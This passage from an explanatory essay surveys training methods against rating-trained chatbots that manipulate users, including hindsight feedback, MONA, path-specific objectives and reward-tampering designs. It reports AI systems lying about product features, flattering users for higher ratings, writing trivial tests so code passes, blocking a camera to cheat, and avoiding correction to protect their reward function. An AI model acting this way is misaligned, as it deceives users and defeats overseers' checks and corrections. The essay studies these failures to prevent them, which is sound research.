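The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, but the user had to ask about them. True utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When training used immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three had it. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight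 said that none did.

A language model supplied all the feedback in training. Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, each of whom shopped with one version. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement and chose whether to return it. Afterward, all participants rated the chatbot again.

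| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row matters most for end-of-conversation ratings. Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the outcome, so a developer who collected only the usual rating couldn't have told which one was misleading people.

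This is good evidence about false statements that the user can soon check. It is weaker evidence about influence that builds up over a conversation, because participants chose from three fixed actions, had at most two rounds of questions and read answers generated in advance. Also, people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating. A chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would therefore have escaped a penalty, much as Williams and colleagues' filtered model did when it talked users out of booking.

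Hindsight does less to reduce the effect of the evaluator's mood, since the evaluator still knows how the conversation went and may still find the assistant charming. The benchmark results fit this. Hindsight training raised the average score on a standard hallucination test, where higher is better, from 0.44 to 0.50, but lowered the score on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, only from 0.685 to 0.667.

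Asking for a later judgement can make the problem worse when Bob's preferences have been influenced, because he will then look back on the process with approval. Liang and colleagues avoid this by treating the user's preferences as fixed, which is reasonable for someone buying a television.

### Shortening the horizon

Another approach keeps the same rater but changes which messages get credit for her ratings. When the user rates each of three messages and $\lambda = 0.3$, early flattery increases the total reward only because her better mood also raises the later ratings. If training credits each message only with the rating that directly follows it, the flattering message gets −0.3 and training discourages flattery.

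With $\lambda = 0.8$, the same change does not remove the incentive. Flattery alone now raises the first rating by 0.2, because the user reads the message before she rates it, and its effect on her mood changes the rating within the same turn. A one-step system has no incentive to prepare the user for later, but it still has a strong incentive to flatter, mislead or soothe her in the message she is about to rate.

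Per-turn credit also discards the benefit of a good question, such as whether the traveller needs her money before Friday. *MONA*, whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, deals with this by adding an overseer's forecast to the reward. The trained policy chooses the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves what comes later. An overseer can approve the question about Friday because its usefulness is easy to foresee. A false warning about a three-week wait would get no such approval, provided the overseer recognises it as false or sees no use in it.

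The paper proves that an agent trained this way has a control incentive over the current state, the current reward and the current approval, but none over later states and rewards. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over all of them. In conversation, the method's weakness is the remaining incentive to control current approval. *MONA* states that the method does not solve sycophancy in single responses and recommends combining it with better oversight of individual actions.

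The guarantee also depends on where the approval comes from. The overseer may predict the consequences of the agent's action but must not use the observed ones. If a developer fits the approval model to users' final ratings, any opening message that raises those ratings will earn approval, and the agent will again have an incentive to influence later ratings. The overseer has to judge whether a message will help the traveller rather than whether she will give a five.

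This requirement conflicts with feedback from real hindsight. Real outcomes correct an evaluator's false beliefs, but they can also give an early message credit for consequences that nobody foresaw or understood. Simulated outcomes are also forecasts, so they may avoid the conflict if the simulator doesn't learn from conversations that the policy has influenced.

The language-model experiments in *MONA* have two steps and no user. In one, a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so a trivial program could pass. The version trained with *MONA* did worse on its own tests but much better on separate, high-quality ones.

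A third test uses a small grid in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data released with the original paper, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none with exact approval. Heath then replaced exact approval with two learned models, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating, and used the difference between them as the reward. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with exact approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, which probably explains much of the gap. The short training also makes the absence of cheating weak evidence, since an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat either.

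Even with a perfect overseer, the agent won't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to appreciate. In January 2025, *MONA* advised against using the method on then-current systems for this reason, judging that the risks it addresses were still limited. That advice concerns strategies beyond human understanding. People can easily understand a false warning about refunds, so a customer-service company might reasonably judge the tradeoff differently.

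### Scoring a message as if the user hadn't changed

Farquhar and colleagues keep the long horizon and remove the influence from the calculation. Their **path-specific objective** scores an action by the return it would earn if the delicate part of the environment, here the user's mood, had followed the course it would take under a default action:

$$U_{\text{path}}(a) = q(a) + \lambda\, m(\bar a).$$

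In the formula, the candidate action $a$ determines the quality of the help, and the default action $\bar a$ determines the mood. If the default is to work on the problem, the mood is 0 whatever the assistant does.

| First turn | User's rating | Path-specific score, default is work | Path-specific score, default is flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1.0 | 1.0 | $1.0 + \lambda$ |
| Flatter | $0.4 + \lambda$ | 0.4 | $0.4 + \lambda$ |

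Flattery loses its mood bonus, and work scores 0.6 higher than flattery at every value of $\lambda$. The ranking is the same even with a strange default such as flattery, because both options then receive the bonus. The default matters more when mood changes the value of the help. Suppose a cheerful traveller would score a joke at +0.5 and an upset traveller would score it at −0.5. If the default action would leave her upset, the joke scores −0.5, even if the assistant has already cheered her up.

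The policy can still respond to changes that it had no reason to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. Ordinary training favours pushing, for a reward of 10, while the path-specific objective favours the long way round, for a reward of 1. But if the agent pushes the person in by accident, it takes the short path. A dialogue system trained with the path-specific objective would have no incentive to cheer a user up for the rating, but it could still adapt if she cheered up for her own reasons.

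Using the objective requires three things that are hard to get in conversation.

The developer needs a default for the person's state. Farquhar and colleagues prefer one obtained by simulating the effects of a trustworthy policy. If she can't do that, she can use a rule for how the state usually develops or freeze it at its current value. The default must not depend on what the assistant actually chose, or the incentive comes back.

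The developer also needs a model of the user. In the example with $\lambda = 0.8$, the user rates flattery 1.2 and work 1.0, but these ratings don't show that the 1.2 consists of 0.4 for help and 0.8 for mood. Farquhar and colleagues note that, except for effects one step ahead, experiments alone can't identify the quantity they want. With a simulator, the developer can measure it by rerunning the same conversation with the simulated user's mood set by hand, but the result is only as accurate as the simulation of mood.

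Finally, the person's state has to be **stable**, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. This matters because a system with no incentive to change someone may still change her. The researchers tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. It slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. A chatbot that learned a flattering style from its original training text could likewise keep it, since the objective neither rewards nor penalizes flattery's effect on mood.

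Deciding what counts as delicate is harder for a chatbot than for a recommender, because much of a chatbot's help consists of changing what the user believes. If the developer treats the traveller's beliefs as delicate and chooses a plain, accurate answer as the default, the assistant gains nothing from giving her a false warning or from telling her the truth. The score is calculated as if she already had accurate beliefs, so the assistant could leave out the ten-day figure without lowering its score. The developer would have to treat some beliefs, such as how long a wait is normal, as delicate and leave others, such as which form to fill in, to the ordinary reward. Farquhar and colleagues call this choice a complicated ethical decision.

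### Reward functions that the agent can't usefully change

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes two families of designs that Farquhar and colleagues treat as special cases of their own approach. Both allow the user's judgement to change but try to remove the agent's incentive to change it.

In **current-reward-function optimisation**, the agent plans the rest of the interaction using the current reward function. At the start of the two-turn example, the user's mood is neutral, so the agent scores work at 1.0 and flattery at 0.4. On the next turn, it would use whatever standards she has by then. Under the initial-reward objective, the agent would instead judge a year of conversations by the standards of the first day.

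If the reward function can change, the agent may prefer one plan now and another later. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its present reward function, because its later actions will depend on the reward function it has then. In the paper's grid of rocks and diamonds, this agent avoids the user who would correct it and keeps gathering rocks. A chatbot like this might steer a user away from facts that would change what she asks of it.

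The other version plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later actions, even though that is false. It therefore gains nothing by protecting the function, and in the grid it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. But its guarantee doesn't cover a user whose mood affects what she types. The design also uses her present standards as they are, so if her expectations have already fallen by accident, the agent only has to meet the lower ones.

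**Uninfluenceable learning** treats the user's feedback as evidence about a reward function that the agent can't alter. In the direct version, the agent tries to infer what the user values and discounts ratings it knows are inflated. Suppose it knows that flattery raises her mood by 1 and assumes a mood weight of $\hat\lambda$. After a rating of 1.2 for flattery, it infers a quality of $1.2 - \hat\lambda$. With the correct weight of 0.8, the inferred quality is 0.4, so the agent would choose work over flattery. If the designer assumed a weight below 0.2, the inferred quality would exceed 1.0 and the agent would flatter.

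The agent can't correct that assumption from ratings because it never observes the true reward, so the designer has to specify how feedback arises, including feedback that the agent has distorted. Even with a correct specification, the agent may have an incentive to get more information, and the paper warns that the agent might interrogate the user forcefully. The agent may also ignore a sincere complaint that it wrongly considers uninformative.

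In the counterfactual version, the agent uses the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the traveller's case, the reward depends on how she would judge this conversation if she had been talking to a plain and accurate assistant. The developer no longer has to specify how every distorted rating arises, but does have to predict the traveller's judgement after a conversation that never took place. The agent may also ignore good reasons for the traveller to change her mind. If an honest explanation in the real conversation persuades her to prefer a hotel voucher, the reward still reflects a preference for cash, because the counterfactual traveller never heard the explanation.

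An easier change is decoupled approval, which Farquhar and colleagues also include in their framework. The user gives feedback on an action other than the one the assistant took. If flattery makes her more generous, she gives a higher score to some other reply, so flattery gets no special benefit. In a chat, the user would have to judge messages she never received, which she may find confusing.

### Allowing for preferences that change

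Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for systems whose users' preferences change, including three meant to respect those changes without rewarding the system for directing them.

The **natural-shifts** objective judges each turn by the preferences the person would have had at that time without the system:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\mathrm{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

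Without the system's influence, Bob would stay in his natural state, so every conspiracy theory scores −100 and the system should never show him one. Charlie, the user of the therapy chatbot, also does better than under a frozen reward function. If he would have begun to question his unhealthy thoughts anyway, the objective scores later turns by the more sceptical judgement he would have had by then. But if he would never have questioned them without help, the objective leaves out the better judgement that therapy might give him. It also fails Derek, because he would have gone on wanting to be a poet and the system would therefore turn him into an unhappy one.

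The **constrained real-time** objective lets the person judge each turn as she is at that turn, but allows only policies that leave the course of her preferences unchanged:

$$P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi) = P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}).$$

This objective rules out influence by definition. If the person's state includes her mood and beliefs, it also rules out an apology that comforts her or an answer that teaches her something. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing.

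**ParetoUD** permits influence, but only if every version of the person prefers the result to having no system at all. Writing $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the total reward when state $\theta$ judges every turn, the condition is

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\mathrm{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, it selects those that nobody could improve for one version of the person without making another version worse off.

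ParetoUD works best in the flattery example. Suppose doing nothing has a quality of 0, and a good mood adds $\lambda$ to the score of every option. In either mood, work beats flattery and flattery beats doing nothing, so ParetoUD selects work even when the user's actual ratings favour flattery. However, the developer would need to know how the user would judge each conversation in each mood, and a real user gives only one score in one mood. The two versions of Bob disagree completely, so only doing nothing is acceptable under ParetoUD. The same is true of Diana, so the system is not allowed to nudge her to exercise.

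The weaknesses of all eight objectives fall into a pattern:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts at each turn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that turn | Favours changing her if her later scores rise enough |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores the objections she had before she changed |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in her first preferences, or still change her |
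| Natural shifts | The person as she would have been without the system | Gives up on improving her judgement, and can still change her |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that turn, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at that turn, one turn at a time | Still favours influence that works at once |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system can still move her away from it |
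| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful. They built small examples to expose failures, so the result shows that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. It also doesn't rule out a ninth objective that works. But the problem remained even when they assumed complete knowledge of how each person would judge everything in every state, so better measurement alone wouldn't solve it.

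Good teachers and friends change people all the time, usually in ways those people accept, without a general theory of which version of a person should decide. Carroll and colleagues make this point and take it as a reason for cautious optimism that AI assistants could make acceptable trade-offs too. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that nothing can be built until philosophers agree. It is less reassuring about training on ratings, because friends don't adjust their behaviour to maximise a score collected from thousands of people. An assistant trained on ratings is more like a waiter who lives on tips. Most waiters are helpful, but a restaurant that wanted customers to get honest advice on the menu would probably not rely on tips to achieve it.

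### What have researchers tried on language models?

Hindsight feedback has the most direct evidence because Liang and colleagues used it to train language models to advise users, then tested the models with real people. They found a benefit in a setting where the consequences were simple and could be revealed quickly. They acknowledge that complex situations with several stages would need more elaborate simulations.

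Dialogue researchers often score one turn at a time, though usually for convenience. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) trains its agents on single turns, with the full conversation so far as context, and calls this a well-established approach. Its reward also penalises messages that don't advance the conversation's final goal. Training on single turns can therefore still favour long-term effects, so a developer who wants a short horizon has to check both what the reward measures and how many turns training optimises over.

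Third-party ratings have been used for longer, including expert scores to train spoken dialogue systems, but those systems had little power to influence anyone. *MONA*'s experiments with language models involve code and loan applications. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on the ice-cream grid and the simulated recommender. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates its designs on grids and leaves practical algorithms to future work, and Carroll and colleagues give only formal examples for their objectives. The designs with the strongest guarantees against influence have thus been tested in the settings least like a real conversation, partly because those guarantees require a model of the user's mind that a chatbot's developer doesn't have.
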